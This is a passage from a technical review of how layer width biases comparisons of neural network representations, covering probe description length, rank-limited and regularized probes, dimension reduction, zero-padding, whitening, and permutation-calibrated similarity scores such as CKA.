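From the word embeddings, the probe predicts the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but they take almost twice as many bits to encode. The probe can learn the random tags only word by word, which takes more data.

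Voita and Titov repeated the test with ten probes of different sizes. On the first layer, the description length of the real tags varied only from 87 to 96 kilobits, while that of the control tags varied from 477 to 790. But the probes differed only in their hidden layers, and the ELMo layer was always 1,024 wide, so the narrow range for the real tags doesn't show that description length is independent of the width of the representation.

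#### How width lengthens the code

Width affects the code length through the probe's learning curve. By a standard approximation, an unregularized linear probe with m parameters, trained on t labels, needs about 0.72 × m/t more bits per new label than a probe with the best possible weights, provided that t is much larger than m. Encoding the next t labels with this probe therefore takes about 0.72 × m extra bits, regardless of t.

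In the earlier example, where two classes differ by two standard deviations along one direction, a code that uses the best weights takes about 0.51 bits per label at any width. With 100,000 labels, the last three blocks contain 87,500 labels and take about 45,000 bits with those weights. Learning the weights adds about 140 bits at width 64 and 1,700 at width 768. With 10,000 labels, the extra bits per block would stay about the same but the rest of the code would be a tenth as long, so width would change the total by a larger percentage.

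Description length can be compared across widths as a measure of how much data a particular kind of probe needs to learn a particular set of labels. But it does not separate the network's contribution from the difficulty of finding the useful directions in a wide layer. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses the online code partly because it accounts for the probe's complexity and is more comparable across models. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) more precisely describes the code as depending on the learning algorithm but including no explicit penalty for complexity. Many studies, including the one on subphonemes, divide the length of a code that uses no model by the description length. This adjusts for the number of labels and classes, but not for width.

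Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights and removes units that the probe does not need. On the word embeddings, the probe for real tags kept 406 of the 1,024 coordinates. Dropping useless coordinates could make the code length less sensitive to width, but the number of bits needed for the weights depends on the researcher's prior over their values.

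### Can one layer contain more information than another?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues question whether such comparisons make sense at all. They define the goal of probing as estimating mutual information:

information = uncertainty about the label − uncertainty about the label given the activations

Apart from sampling error, a probe's average log loss on new inputs can only overestimate the second term. Every probe therefore tends to underestimate the information, and the most accurate probe comes closest. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however complex.

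They then point out that, by the data-processing inequality, the activations cannot contain more information about a word's tag than the sentence does. If every word in every sentence also gets a different vector, one could in principle recover the sentence from the vector, so the vector contains just as much information about the tag. An ideal probe would then do equally well on any two such layers, whatever their widths, since even a single real number could take a different value for every sentence.

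Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's vectors cannot contain less information about a word's tag than fastText's, because they also identify the word. But the estimates for BERT were lower in six of the eleven languages. Across all eleven, they ranged from 0.13 bits below fastText in Turkish to 0.27 bits above it in Korean. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning from a limited training set.

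The usual reply is that probes measure how easy the information is to extract, not whether it is present. Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a legitimate aim and call for a rigorous definition of ease. Their argument still matters for comparisons across widths. If two layers both preserve the input, a difference in their probe scores is specific to the probe and the amount of data used, so researchers have to justify their choice of probe.

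Choi and colleagues propose measuring ease by the margin between classes. They prove that, for two equally common and linearly separable classes, a linear probe's estimate of the information can come within e^(−margin) of the true value. But they measure the margin in the probe's output, so multiplying all weights by ten also multiplies the margin by ten. The measure is informative only if something limits the weights, and a limit that suits one layer may not suit another with a different width or scale.

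### Accuracy–complexity curves

Another way to define ease is by how complex a probe must be to reach a given accuracy. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) train many probes on each representation and keep those that no other probe beats in both simplicity and accuracy. These probes form a curve, and the area under it over a fixed range of complexity gives a single score.

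Comparing representations only with very simple probes can mislead. In part-of-speech tagging, vectors that only identify the word beat BERT with such probes, because the word alone usually determines the tag. On the harder task of predicting the full grammatical structure of English sentences, the area was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors. In Marathi, however, fastText scored slightly higher than BERT, at 0.27 versus 0.25.

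The result depends on how one measures complexity. Pimentel and colleagues use three measures:

- the rank of the weight matrix;
- its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values and so reflects the size of the weights;
- the probe's accuracy on its own training data after they shuffle the labels.

The nuclear norm can make a wide layer look better. If a layer contains every coordinate four times, a probe can place a quarter of each weight on each copy. The predictions stay the same and the layer has gained no information, but the nuclear norm falls by half.

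Limiting the number of weights has the opposite effect, because a probe on a wider layer must then have fewer hidden units. A probe for 45 tags with a hidden layer of 100 units has about 81,000 weights at width 768 and 414,000 at width 4,096. With a limit of 81,000 weights, the probe on the wider layer could have only about 20 hidden units. Probes can also differ in size unintentionally when researchers compare models. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes with the same hidden layers had 46 million parameters on Qwen3-4B and 86 million on Gemma-4-31B.

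*Does My Representation Capture X?* (Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues, 2021), which introduces the probing software Probe-Ably, warns that smaller representations may reach their highest accuracy with less complex probes and so appear better than larger ones. It advises comparing representations of the same size where possible, and otherwise testing a wide range of probe complexities. In practice, the range should extend until accuracy levels off for both representations.

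Accuracy on shuffled training labels is the most direct of the three measures because it shows how much a probe can memorize on a given layer. But on layers wide enough for a linear probe to fit any labels, this measure cannot distinguish a linear probe from a more complex one.

### Rank-limited probes

A probe of rank r first reduces a layer's d coordinates to r numbers and predicts the classes from those. Hewitt and Liang found that a small r lowers accuracy on the real task only slightly. Limiting their linear probe for 45 tags to rank 10 lowered its real accuracy from 97.2% to 97.0% and its control accuracy from 71.2% to 64.0%. In a probe with a hidden layer, reducing that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered real accuracy from 97.3% to 97.2% and control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%. Most of the capacity of these probes was therefore unnecessary for the real task.

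But a rank limit does not give probes on different layers the same capacity. Ignoring constants, a linear probe of rank r for K classes has

r × (d + K − r)

independent weights. For rank 10 and 45 tags, that is about 10,600 at width 1,024 and 41,300 at width 4,096. The limit fixes how many directions the probe can use, but it still chooses them from all d dimensions. With two classes, it has no effect at all, because an ordinary linear probe then needs only one direction.

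### Tuning the penalty for each layer

A penalty on large weights limits a probe more gradually. As the DINOv3 results showed, using the same penalty for all layers can be unfair because the layers may differ in scale and spectrum. The usual alternative is to choose the penalty for each layer separately:

penalty for a layer = the value with the lowest error on held-out training data

This gives every layer the same selection procedure instead of the same penalty. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, extend the idea to the type of probe, since one representation may need a linear classifier and another a small neural network. They tune many classifiers on each representation and report the best. Training accuracy would not have been enough to choose between encoders, because a linear classifier fitted every part-of-speech label in the training data for four of their five encoders and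 99.97% for the fifth.

Tuning the ridge penalty removes an avoidable disadvantage, but useful directions in a wide layer are still hard to find. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels and one useful direction, the wide layer scored lower than the narrow one even with the best ridge penalty. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) instead tunes the number of principal directions, and finds that this matches or beats using the full width of Pythia models on a sentiment task. For small datasets, the best number of directions was lower in models with longer pretraining, so a number tuned on one model may not suit another.

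One could also choose the penalties so that every probe has the same effective number of weights. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) shows that this is not enough. Braun looks for signs that a language model saw a benchmark during training. One probe is trained to distinguish benchmark items from comparable unseen items using the model's activations, and a second is trained to do so using surface features of the text. The difference in their accuracy is meant to reveal memorization.

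Braun simulated models that had memorized nothing and whose activations had width 96. Enlarging the set of surface features from 96 to 1,200 lowered the control probe's accuracy from 65% to 57%, although the features separated the two groups equally well and the effective number of weights stayed the same. This widened the difference between the two probes and raised the false alarm rate from 3% to 99%. A wide control probe can therefore be so weak that a model appears to have memorized data when it has not.

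Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes with depth, using layer weights that sum to zero so that the control's score cancels. This works if all the network's layers have the same width. If the widths differ, the errors of the layers' own probes also differ and do not cancel.

If the penalty for a control probe is tuned separately on random labels, it might be much stronger than the penalty for the real probe, and the control would then understate how much the real probe can memorize. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this by training each control probe with the penalty chosen for the corresponding real probe.

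### Untrained networks of the same width

The most direct control for claims about learning is a network with the same architecture and random weights:

contribution of training = score of the trained network − score of the untrained one

Both networks have the same width, so their probes have the same number of weights. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all weights above them with random matrices. In the first layer above the embeddings, they found:

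| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8 | 95.7 | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4 | 77.6 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Type of dependency | 94.0 | 90.3 | 74 | 106 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2 | 69.1 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

For parts of speech, training the model adds only 2.1 points of accuracy, but it shortens the code by a third. Accuracy is already close to its maximum with random weights, while the length of the code also depends on how many labels the probe needs to reach a given accuracy.

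The same ceiling complicates comparisons across widths. In the DINOv3 family, training improved R² less as width grew, but the widest untrained network already scored 0.74, so training could add at most 0.26. Training achieved 75% of the possible improvement at width 384 and 65% at width 1,024, a much less steep decline than in the raw difference. A study should therefore report the trained and untrained scores as well as their difference.

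Random vectors cannot replace an untrained network as a control. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes on random embeddings and on random labels for seven language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. A random vector assigned to an input contains no information about that input, so a probe can only guess on new data. An untrained network passes on information about its input, and a wider one often makes more of that information linearly readable. Only the untrained network shows how much of a score comes from this effect.

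Hewitt and Liang combined the untrained baseline with control tasks. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task, was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. Since the real accuracies are nearly equal, this gap arises because the control task was easier on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing individual words, while the probe on ELMo had to use what the network had learned about their context.

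## Bringing representations to a common width

The probe controls don't change the layers' width. Another approach is to transform the layers before scoring so that both have the same number of coordinates. This doesn't make the layers fully comparable, because many scores depend on effective dimension, which most of these transformations leave unequal.

The table applies the common transformations to two layers. The narrow one has width 768 and equal variance in all directions. The wide one has width 4,096, with 90% of its variance in one direction that is spread evenly over its units, and the rest shared equally among the other directions. The values assume unlimited inputs:

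| Transformation | Narrow layer: width | Effective dimension | Wide layer: width | Effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 768 | 768 | 4,096 | 1.2 |
| First 128 principal components | 128 | 128 | 128 | 1.0 |
| Components holding 99% of variance | 761 | 761 | 3,687 | 1.2 |
| Random projection to 128 | 128 | 110 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Random 128 units | 128 | 128 | 128 | 1.2 |
| Zero-padding to 4,096 | 4,096 | 768 | 4,096 | 1.2 |
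| Whitening | 768 | 768 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Standardizing each unit | 768 | 768 | 4,096 | 1.2 |

No single row gives both layers the same width and the same effective dimension.

### Principal components

Keeping a fixed number of principal components gives the layers equal width but not an equal share of retained variance. In the example, 128 components hold 17% of the narrow layer's variance and 90% of the wide layer's. Keeping a fixed share of the variance, as SVCCA does, leaves the layers with different numbers of components.

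Both versions discard the weakest directions, which may carry the property of interest. Suppose a layer of width 768 has 128 directions with variance 1 and 640 with variance 0.1. Two classes differ only along one of the weak directions, where their means are six standard deviations apart. A linear probe on the full layer can reach 99.9% accuracy. The first 128 components contain two thirds of the variance but no information about the classes, so accuracy falls to 50%. A random projection to 128 dimensions preserves a little of the difference between the classes, so a probe can reach about 62%.

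Word vectors show the same effect in milder form. Raunak, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, split 300-dimensional vectors into the top, middle and bottom 100 components, averaged them over each sentence, and trained classifiers on the results. One task was to predict the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree:

| Word vectors | Variance, top 100 | Variance, bottom 100 | Tree-depth accuracy, top | Tree-depth accuracy, bottom |
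|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 75% | 9% | 50.7 | 56.8 |
| word2vec | 63% | 15% | 42.5 | 44.6 |
| GloVe | 53% | 10% | 28.2 | 26.9 |

Raunak and colleagues conclude that the grammatical information in a component is independent of its variance. Variance is a better guide to other properties. On nine sentence-classification tasks with the same three sets of vectors, the top components scored higher than the bottom ones in 25 of 27 comparisons. One exception was recognizing question types with word2vec, where the bottom components reached 72.2%, the top ones 70.0% and the full vectors 83.0%.

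Some directions seem dispensable. The 2026 study *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* examines models that embed images and text in a shared space, and identifies noise directions from the spectrum of variances. Removing those directions did not affect image classification accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions generally lowered it. But this tests only one task, and a direction that is noise for recognizing objects may matter for something else.

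In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into the written reasoning of the language model Gemma-2-9B-IT and trained probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow them. They joined the activations from three token positions into a vector of 10,752 coordinates, then reduced it to 128 principal components, a particularly severe reduction. At layer 22, these components retained 52.7% of the variance.

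Reducing the width was reasonable because most of the probes had only 2,000 examples, and a linear probe on all 10,752 coordinates could probably have fitted any labels. But the accuracies describe only the part of the activations that the 128 principal components retain. If a probe fails, the information may be in the 47.3% of the variance that is missing. Jia and Mu mention redundancy between the token positions, but this cannot explain the missing variance. Coordinates that repeat each other share the same principal components, so redundancy would raise the share of variance that the 128 components retain.

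The reported share of retained variance can also be too high, because principal components fit chance patterns in the inputs used to calculate them. If the variance is equal in all 4,096 directions, any 128 directions hold 3% of it, but the first 128 principal components calculated from 1,024 inputs would appear to hold about 24%. Calculating the components on one set of inputs and measuring the retained variance on another avoids this error.

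### Random projection

A random projection multiplies the activations by a random matrix with r columns, so each new coordinate is a random mixture of all the old ones. It does not favour strong directions over weak ones, and it needs no data to choose the mixtures. The usual justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. In a standard version, some projection to r dimensions changes no squared distance among n points by more than a fraction ε if

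r ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

For n = 1,024, the numerator is 4 × 6.93 = 27.7. With ε = 0.1, the denominator is 0.00467, so the bound requires about 5,900 dimensions. Other tolerances give:

| Largest error in a squared distance | Dimensions required for 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 5,900 |
| 20% | about 1,600 |
| 30% | about 770 |
| 50% | about 330 |

The formula does not depend on the original width. For a layer of width 4,096, guaranteeing errors below 10% would require projecting to more than 4,096 dimensions. Allowing errors of up to 30% reduces the requirement to 770 dimensions, but that tolerance is too loose for many purposes. In a layer with an effective dimension of 100, squared distances typically differ from their mean by only 14%, so errors of 30% could change which inputs are neighbours.

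The guarantee bounds the error for the worst of 523,776 pairs, and most pairs have much smaller errors. With normally distributed entries in the random matrix, the typical error in a squared distance is √(2/r), or 5% for r = 768. Scores that average over all pairs can therefore stay accurate even when the projection has no useful guarantee.

What matters for neighbours is the size of this error relative to the differences between distances. Before the projection, squared distances have a relative variance of about 2/D, where D is the effective dimension. The projection adds 2/r. Since the relative variance of the new distances is also 2 divided by the new effective dimension,

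1/new effective dimension ≈ 1/old effective dimension + 1/r

The following values are for layers with independent normal coordinates of equal variance, projected to 256 dimensions. The chance level is for CKA with an unrelated layer of the same kind, using 1,024 inputs. The last column is the neighbour overlap between a layer and its own projection, with k equal to 1% of n:

| Effective dimension before | After | Chance level before | After | Neighbour overlap with the original |
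|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72 | 0.09 | 0.07 | about 0.44 |
| 400 | 156 | 0.28 | 0.13 | about 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 204 | 0.49 | 0.17 | about 0.10 |

Projection narrows the gap in chance levels but does not close it. It also replaces about 90% of the nearest neighbours in the last layer but only about 56% in the first, so it lowers the two layers' scores against a third layer by different amounts.

### Random subsets of units

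Keeping randomly chosen units has a similar effect if each unit encodes a mixture of many directions. Morcos and colleagues used this method to compare networks of different widths with CCA. The method is riskier if single units encode distinct properties, because a random set of 128 units has an 83% chance of omitting any given unit at width 768 and a 97% chance at width 4,096.

Text embeddings keep most of their performance when half of their coordinates are removed at random. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 14 retrieval and 12 classification tasks. After removal, the encoders kept about 90% of their performance in retrieval and 95% in classification. Ten random selections gave nearly the same results, and removing the last half of the coordinates also made little difference.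 The rankings of retrieved documents before and after removal had a rank correlation above 0.8 for every encoder.

Takeshita and colleagues tested three explanations for why truncating embeddings does little harm: that the embeddings occupy a narrow cone, that their coordinates are redundant, and that a few outlier coordinates determine performance. They found no strong support for any of them. To test the first two, they trained encoders further and checked whether truncation did more harm when the embeddings made better use of the available space. But the shortened embeddings kept 98 to 102% of full performance throughout training, which left very little variation to explain.

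They propose instead that many coordinates are harmful. When they removed one coordinate at a time from E5-large, average classification performance rose for 430 of the 1,024 coordinates. Removing useful and harmful coordinates together would then have little net effect. However, removing a single coordinate changed the average score of about 0.714 by only a few ten-thousandths, so a different selection of test data could change which coordinates count as harmful.

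The calculation for random projections offers a simpler explanation, which doesn't require any coordinate to be harmful. If information is spread over all 1,024 coordinates, removing half of them changes a squared distance by about 4%, after correcting for overall length. If the effective dimension is 100, squared distances before and after the removal would have a correlation of about 0.95.

How well representations tolerate losing dimensions depends on the task and the model. *When Is 0.1% Enough?*, a 2026 study that combines dimension reduction with storing each coordinate in fewer bits, found that gte-Qwen2's performance in classification, clustering and judging similarity stayed nearly constant down to 256 dimensions, but retrieval was already worse at 1,024. Takeshita and colleagues also truncated the vectors that language models use to predict the next token, and performance on some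 text-generation tasks collapsed. The choice of common width can therefore affect which model scores higher.

Random selection is also a poor choice for matryoshka embeddings, whose training concentrates information in the first coordinates. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) compares the first coordinates of three such models with the last coordinates and with shuffled ones. It scores each set by how often nearest neighbours among Wikipedia or arXiv texts share a category. The first coordinates did best in all three models, with the largest advantage at small widths. By contrast, the choice of coordinates mattered little for Tsukagoshi and Sasano's models, and using principal components instead also made little difference.

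### Zero-padding

Some scores require matrices with the same number of columns. The Procrustes distance, for example, rotates one set of points onto another, and a rotation cannot change the number of coordinates. The usual solution is to add columns of zeros to the narrower layer's matrix, which leaves all distances, inner products and variances unchanged.

For the same reason, padding equalizes only the number of columns. In the earlier example of a layer with 25 equally strong directions and a reference with 100, the cosine between the layers after the best rotation is at most 0.5, which is also the limit for CKA. Padding does not change this cosine limit.

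The chance level depends on the original widths, even after padding. For two unrelated layers with independent normal coordinates and 1,024 inputs, the cosine after the best rotation is about 0.21 if both have width 64, about 0.25 if one has width 64 and the other 768, and about 0.7 if both have width 768. Padding the 64-column layer to 768 columns leaves its cosine with the 768-column layer at about 0.25.

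*Peeling the Matryoshka* uses a single probe for embeddings of several lengths. During training, it cuts each batch to a random length between 64 and 768, then pads it back to 768 with zeros. Without this variation, the probe might rely on later coordinates that are zero in the shortened embeddings. The short embeddings still contain less information, so padding them to the same size does not make the probe's scores a comparison at equal width.

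### Whitening and standardization

Whitening divides the component along each principal direction by its standard deviation, so every direction has variance 1. This removes differences in spectrum, but the effective dimension then equals the number of directions, which still differs between layers. Whitening also discards information about which directions had high variance.

For CKA, this undoes the weighting by variance. After whitening, CKA equals the sum of the squared canonical correlations divided by √(d₁d₂), and its chance level is

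√(d₁d₂)/(n − 1)

With 10,000 inputs, two unrelated layers like the wide one in the example have a chance level of about 0.0001, and whitening raises it to 0.41. If a layer has at least n − 1 independent coordinates, whitening it on n inputs makes all the inputs equally far apart. Nearest neighbours and silhouettes then carry no information, and any two such layers have a CKA of 1.

Keeping r principal components and then whitening them gives both layers the same width, effective dimension and chance level. The chance level is r/(n − 1), or 0.125 for r = 128 and n = 1,024 inputs. However, this method loses both weak directions and differences in strength. The choice of components can also be unstable. In the wide layer of the example, components 2 to 128 are an arbitrary selection from 4,095 equally strong directions. Two selections based on different inputs would share so little that the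 layer's CKA with itself, after whitening, would be only about 0.04.

Standardizing each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 is gentler because it leaves the correlations between units in place. If q is the average squared correlation between two different units, the resulting effective dimension is

d / (1 + (d − 1)q)

With q = 0.01, the effective dimension is 89 at width 768 and 98 at width 4,096. Standardized layers of different widths can therefore have similar effective dimensions if their units are similarly correlated, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they are.

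As with the GDV, the result of standardization depends on the choice of axes. In the wide layer of the example, all units already have equal variance, so standardization leaves the effective dimension at 1.2. If a single unit carried the dominant direction instead, standardization would raise the effective dimension to 4,096. It would also give a nearly constant unit as much weight as any other, even if that unit's small variations were only noise.

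Rescaling can matter more than width in practice. Eger and colleagues measured how well the cosine between two sentence embeddings predicted human ratings of similarity. They then standardized each coordinate, scaled every vector to length 1, and measured again:

| Encoder | Width | Correlation before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe vectors | 300 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Averaged word2vec vectors | 300 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
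| Averaged word2vec vectors | 800 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 512 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sent2Vec | 700 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

InferSent's lead over GloVe shrank from 26 points to 5 without any change in width. Across all nine encoders tested, the gap between best and worst fell from 29 points to 9, and Sent2Vec replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder at the top. Eger and colleagues saw smaller gains with trained classifiers, but those gains also changed some rankings. They recommend testing each encoder on each task with and without normalization to decide whether to use it. This is sensible for finding the best use of an encoder, but if a score is meant to describe distances in the original layer, standardization changes what it measures.

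### Dividing a score by the width

Instead of changing the representations, one can divide the score by the number of coordinates. Darrin, Formont and colleagues (2024), in *When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?*, do this in a method for ranking embedding models without labelled data. The idea is that a good embedding should make it possible to predict other embeddings of the same inputs. The score is calculated in four steps:

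1. Fit a probability distribution to the embeddings of a target model, and estimate their uncertainty from it.
2. Train a small network to predict this distribution from the embedding that is being evaluated, and estimate the remaining uncertainty.
3. Subtract the second value from the first, and divide by the width of the target.
4. Repeat this for all other models as targets, and take the median.

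Without the division by width, wide targets produced larger values, because their estimated uncertainty grew roughly linearly with width. Darrin and colleagues use width as a substitute for the uncertainty itself. Dividing by the uncertainty would give the share of it that the prediction removes, but the uncertainty of a continuous variable can be negative, so the ratio would not give a meaningful ranking.

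The resulting ranking agreed closely with average performance on real tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for text models on 56 tasks and 0.94 for models of molecules on 31 tasks. Without the division, the correlation for text was positive but much weaker. Width alone had a rank correlation with performance of 0.62 for text and −0.47 for molecules, so the score's agreement with performance is not simply due to favouring wide or narrow models.

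These results justify the division for this ranking, but not as a general correction for width. The division uses the target's width, not the evaluated model's. All models are compared on nearly the same targets, so the division mainly keeps the values for wide and narrow targets on the same scale. A wide model can still gain from having more coordinates to predict with.

Dividing by width makes sense when a score is a sum to which every coordinate contributes about equally. If a prediction removes one bit of uncertainty about each of a target's 300 independent coordinates, the total is 300 bits, or one bit per coordinate. With 600 such coordinates, the total doubles and the value per coordinate stays the same. But if the additional 300 coordinates are instead unpredictable noise, the total stays at 300 bits and the value per coordinate falls to 0.5. The GDV's division by √d has the same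 weakness.

The estimation method also contributes to the linear growth. To limit the number of parameters, Darrin and colleagues combine several normal distributions that each treat the coordinates as independent. Repeated coordinates therefore count roughly as new ones, although they add no information. Dividing by width largely cancels this error. An estimator that accounted for the repetition would not need the correction, and dividing its result by width would penalize a layer for harmless copies.

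## Correcting scores against shuffled inputs

Permutation calibration shuffles the inputs to measure the chance level of each comparison, then adjusts the score without transforming the layers. After the adjustment, zero represents chance level at every width, but the sizes of nonzero scores are still not comparable across widths.

### The procedure

Gröger and colleagues calibrate a similarity score between layers A and B in four steps:

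1. Compute the score s for the true pairing of the inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of B at random and compute the score again. Do this K times.
3. Sort the true score and the K shuffled scores from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the value at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false alarms.
4. Rescale the score so that the threshold becomes 0 and the maximum stays 1. Replace negative results by 0.

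For a score with a maximum of 1, the last step is

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

With K = 200 and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 191st of 201 values, so the calibrated score is above zero only if the true pairing ranks among the top ten. The procedure also gives a p-value:

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1)

If the layers are unrelated, the true pairing is one more random pairing, so its score is equally likely to land at any of the 201 positions in the ranking. Its probability of landing in the top ten is 10/201, just under 5%. This holds for any score, width and number of inputs, except that ties can lower the probability. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

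The shuffles take little compute for CKA and neighbour overlap, because a program can compute the Gram matrices or neighbour lists once and then relabel the inputs for each shuffle. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers for CKA and 52 for neighbour overlap. CCA, however, needs a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, although the threshold had already settled after about 50.

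### Inputs that come in groups

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that if the layers are unrelated, the true pairing is statistically no different from a shuffled one. Grouped inputs violate this assumption. Suppose the inputs are 1,000 frames from ten videos, and the 100 frames of each video have almost identical activations. Even if two layers arrange the ten videos in unrelated ways, the true pairing matches whole groups of similar frames with each other, while a shuffle breaks up these groups.

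If both layers have an effective dimension of 3, the average CKA over shuffled frames is 3/999 = 0.003. Two unrelated arrangements of ten videos have an average CKA of 3/9 = 0.33, because there are effectively only ten different inputs. Nearly every pair of unrelated layers would therefore pass a test against shuffled frames.

When inputs come in groups, such as frames from the same video or tokens from the same text, the shuffles should preserve those groups. For video, exchanging whole videos tests whether the layers arrange the videos similarly, and shuffling frames within each video tests whether they arrange the frames of a video similarly.

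### Tests on artificial layers

Gröger and colleagues tested calibration with 200 shuffles on independent random layers, using 128 to 4,096 inputs and widths from 128 to 2,048. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to number of inputs (d/n), while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, including for distributions with many extreme values. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. When the layers shared a signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength.

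Calibrated CKA also agreed closely with debiased CKA. The earlier example, in which matching coordinates have correlation 0.5 and the true CKA is 0.25, shows why:

| d/n | Raw CKA | Mean of shuffled scores | Raw minus mean | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The last column shows scores rescaled with the mean of the shuffled scores instead of the threshold. With 1,024 inputs, using the threshold would lower these values by only about 0.002.

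Rescaling also works for regression scores, where it gives the adjusted R² of statistics textbooks. In the earlier example with width 768 and 1,024 inputs, it recovers the true R² of 0.5, since (0.875 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.5.

For CKA, the agreement depends on the two layers having similar effective dimensions, as they did in these tests. If one layer has an effective dimension of 4,096 and the other has one of 20, a true CKA of 0.05 becomes about 0.025 after rescaling with 1,024 inputs. Debiased CKA would stay close to 0.05, so it is the better choice for layers with very different spectra.

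### Subtracting the mean and z-scores

A simpler correction subtracts the mean of the shuffled scores without rescaling. In the table, the same true similarity then appears as 0.21 when d/n is 0.19 and as 0.03 when d/n is 8. Gröger and colleagues found that mean subtraction brings unrelated layers to zero as reliably as rescaling does, but a test on unrelated layers cannot reveal that it also shrinks the scores of related ones.

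A z-score divides the difference by the standard deviation of the shuffled scores. In the example, it is about 180 in all three rows if there are 1,024 inputs. With 4,096 inputs it would be about 720, although the layers are no more similar. A z-score therefore measures the strength of evidence against chance, and z-scores are comparable only when the number of inputs is the same. Gröger and colleagues also found that z-scores are unreliable when the shuffled scores are skewed, as they are for CKA in wide layers.

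The threshold also depends on the number of inputs. With 30 inputs, the threshold for debiased CKA is about 0.08, so two layers with a true CKA of 0.05 would usually get a calibrated score of 0. A calibrated score of 0 means that the inputs are not enough to distinguish the similarity from chance, so it doesn't show that the layers have nothing in common.

### A common zero without a common unit

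Suppose a pair of wide layers has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45, and a pair of narrow layers has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.10:

| Pair | Raw score | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15/0.55 = 0.27 |
| Narrow | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40/0.90 = 0.44 |

Calibrating the scores against shuffled inputs reverses the order of the pairs. If the score is CKA and the layers within each pair have similar effective dimensions, the reversal corrects an error in the raw ranking, because most of the wide pair's raw score was due to chance.

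We still can't conclude that the narrow layers share 1.6 times as much as the wide ones. With unlimited inputs, the CKA threshold falls to zero and calibration changes nothing, so the differences in unit and ceiling between narrow and wide layers remain.

Calibration also cannot restore information that a score has lost. If a layer has n − 1 or more independent coordinates, CCA gives 1 for the true pairing and for every shuffle. The threshold is then 1, and the formula divides zero by zero.

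Xiong and colleagues object that setting the zero point by resampling does not correct the bias from sampling inputs or units. They are right about units, because shuffling the inputs leaves the inflated denominator unchanged. In the earlier example with 200 units from each of two identical populations, the calibrated score is about 0.40 instead of 1, as is debiased CKA. For inputs, the objection holds when the effective dimensions differ, but not in the examples above where rescaling recovers the true value.

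### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often do not know which layers of two models correspond, so they score every pair and report the highest result. Models with 24 and 32 layers have M = 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores is naturally higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues prove that for unrelated models

expected highest score ≤ μ + 3σ√(ln M)

where μ is the chance level of each pair and σ describes how far chance scores spread above it. The bound holds even though neighbouring layers have similar scores. It grows slowly, since √(ln M) rises only from 1.2 for 4 pairs to 3.1 for 16,384.

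The effect of luck depends heavily on the number of inputs. For debiased CKA, the following values assume independent pairs with roughly normal chance scores:

| Inputs | Spread of one chance score | Expected best of 4 | Best of 768 | Best of 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.029 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 0.0014 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

With 1,024 inputs, luck adds very little to the score. Differences in chance level between layers are a larger problem for ordinary CKA, because a search for the highest score favours the layers where the chance level is highest. If one of 768 unrelated pairs has a chance level of 0.43 and the others have 0.02, the best score will be about 0.43.

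The correction repeats the search in every shuffle. Each repetition applies one shuffle of the inputs to all layers of the second model, recomputes all M scores and keeps the highest. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the dependence between neighbouring layers. After K repetitions, the observed maximum is calibrated against the K shuffled maxima. Westfall and Young described this procedure for the maximum in 1993, and Gröger and colleagues extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the highest few scores.

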